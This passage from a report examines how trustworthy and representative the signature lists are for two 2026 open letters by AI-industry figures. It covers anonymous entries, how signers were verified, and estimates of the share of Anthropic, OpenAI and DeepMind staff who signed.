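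The list grew quickly. On the first day, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026), made a copy with 1,134 signatories, in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The programmer Simon Willison gave a figure of 1,324 a few days later.

Unlike the earlier letters, this one openly allowed anonymous signatures. In the first day's copy, 267 of the 1,134 entries, or 24 percent, give an employer but no name. Some signers probably withheld their names so their employers wouldn't learn that they wanted the government to be able to slow the employers' work.

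The other 867 entries count as named, but a few give only a single name, such as "Jun" at Google. One belongs to "Roon", the pseudonym of a well-known OpenAI employee. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Roon reported having signed with a real name and said the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon". So somebody handled that entry individually, and Roon knew that the displayed signature differed from the submitted one.

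It is unclear how the organisers confirmed that signers worked where they said they did. Neither the press coverage nor the copied list describes a check of company email addresses, which would have been easy and could have covered the anonymous signers before the organisers hid their names.

Outsiders can still confirm many of the prominent signatures. In a statement that Mowshowitz quoted, Anthropic said that its chief executive, several co-founders and senior staff had signed. Other signers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Dean Ball of OpenAI, said publicly that they had signed. Impersonating someone would also have been harder than on an open petition, because the person named would probably soon have heard about it from colleagues.

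Outsiders cannot check the anonymous entries this way because they don't know whom to contact. A random sample of 300 from the first day's list would include about 70 such entries. Even if every named person in the sample confirmed, the false share could in principle be anywhere from zero to 24 percent. That worst case is very unlikely, but ruling it out means trusting the organisers.

The website let signers publish comments, and 70 of the first 1,134 did. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The pause letter's list gave signers no place to state such reservations.

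No false or withdrawn signature on *Pacing the Frontier* seems to have been reported.

### What share of the employees signed

Only employees of certain companies could sign, so it was possible to calculate what proportion of them did. The AI researcher Andrew Trask did this on the first evening, and Mowshowitz published the result. Nobody could do the same for the pause letter, because anyone could sign it.

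| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The share of employees who signed gives a different impression from the number of signatures. Anthropic had about one and a half times as many signatures as OpenAI, but its employees were nearly three times as likely to sign. More than a thousand AI company employees signed, but they were only 4 percent of the people at these companies.

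The other 24 didn't necessarily disagree. Trask counted on the first evening, when many of them may not have seen the statement, and some who agreed may have been afraid to sign. The signers also weren't a random sample of the staff. Mowshowitz noted that the organisers seemed to have focused on senior people, and that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names had signed.

The numerator and denominator of Trask's fraction are both rough. He counted signatures by searching the website for company names, which can count one person twice. An entry such as "Google DeepMind, Google" contains "Google" twice, and a signer's comment might also mention a company. But akrolsmir's copy from the same day has 533 signatories at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. Those numbers would give 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 percent, so the search method made little difference.

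The employee numbers are less certain because they come from LinkedIn, where people enter their own employers. Some people leave a job without updating their profile, and others never had a profile. The 546 signatures would be 12 percent of Anthropic's employees if it had 4,500 that day, and 8 percent if it had 6,500. Ten false signatures would change the share by less than 0.2 of a percentage point, so errors in the headcount matter much more here than a few fakes.

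The figure for Google has a more serious flaw. Mowshowitz took the 10,219 to be the staff of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He is surely right, because Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people. But the signatures include people from elsewhere in the company, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower than 1.9 percent. The 199 signatures would be less than 0.2 percent of all Google employees. Neither percentage is wrong in itself, but anyone quoting one should say which employees it covers.

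### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety returned to open signatures with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

The Center for AI Safety's accounts differ on who ran the statement. Its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the Center "joined" a coalition in signing. But its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says the Center led the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the Center, so it is the natural place to complain about a false signature.

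On the first day, the form required a full name and an email address; title and affiliation were optional. The organisers promised to email each signer to confirm the signature. The Center had asked for work addresses in 2023, but this form did not, which suited the many writers, campaigners and retired professors who signed. The organisers did not state beside the form whether a person reviewed each entry before it appeared.

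The form had no option to sign anonymously. Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur known online as Beff Jezos, appears under both names, so readers who knew only the pseudonym could recognize him.

The first day's list had about 90 names, many of them eminent. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, put the number at around 430 by Thursday evening, a day after the release. Hiscott and Hendrycks put it at more than 1,000 by 24 November. No false or withdrawn signatures were known by early December, though this is stronger evidence that the signatures were genuine for the eminent signers than for the several hundred less famous people who signed later.
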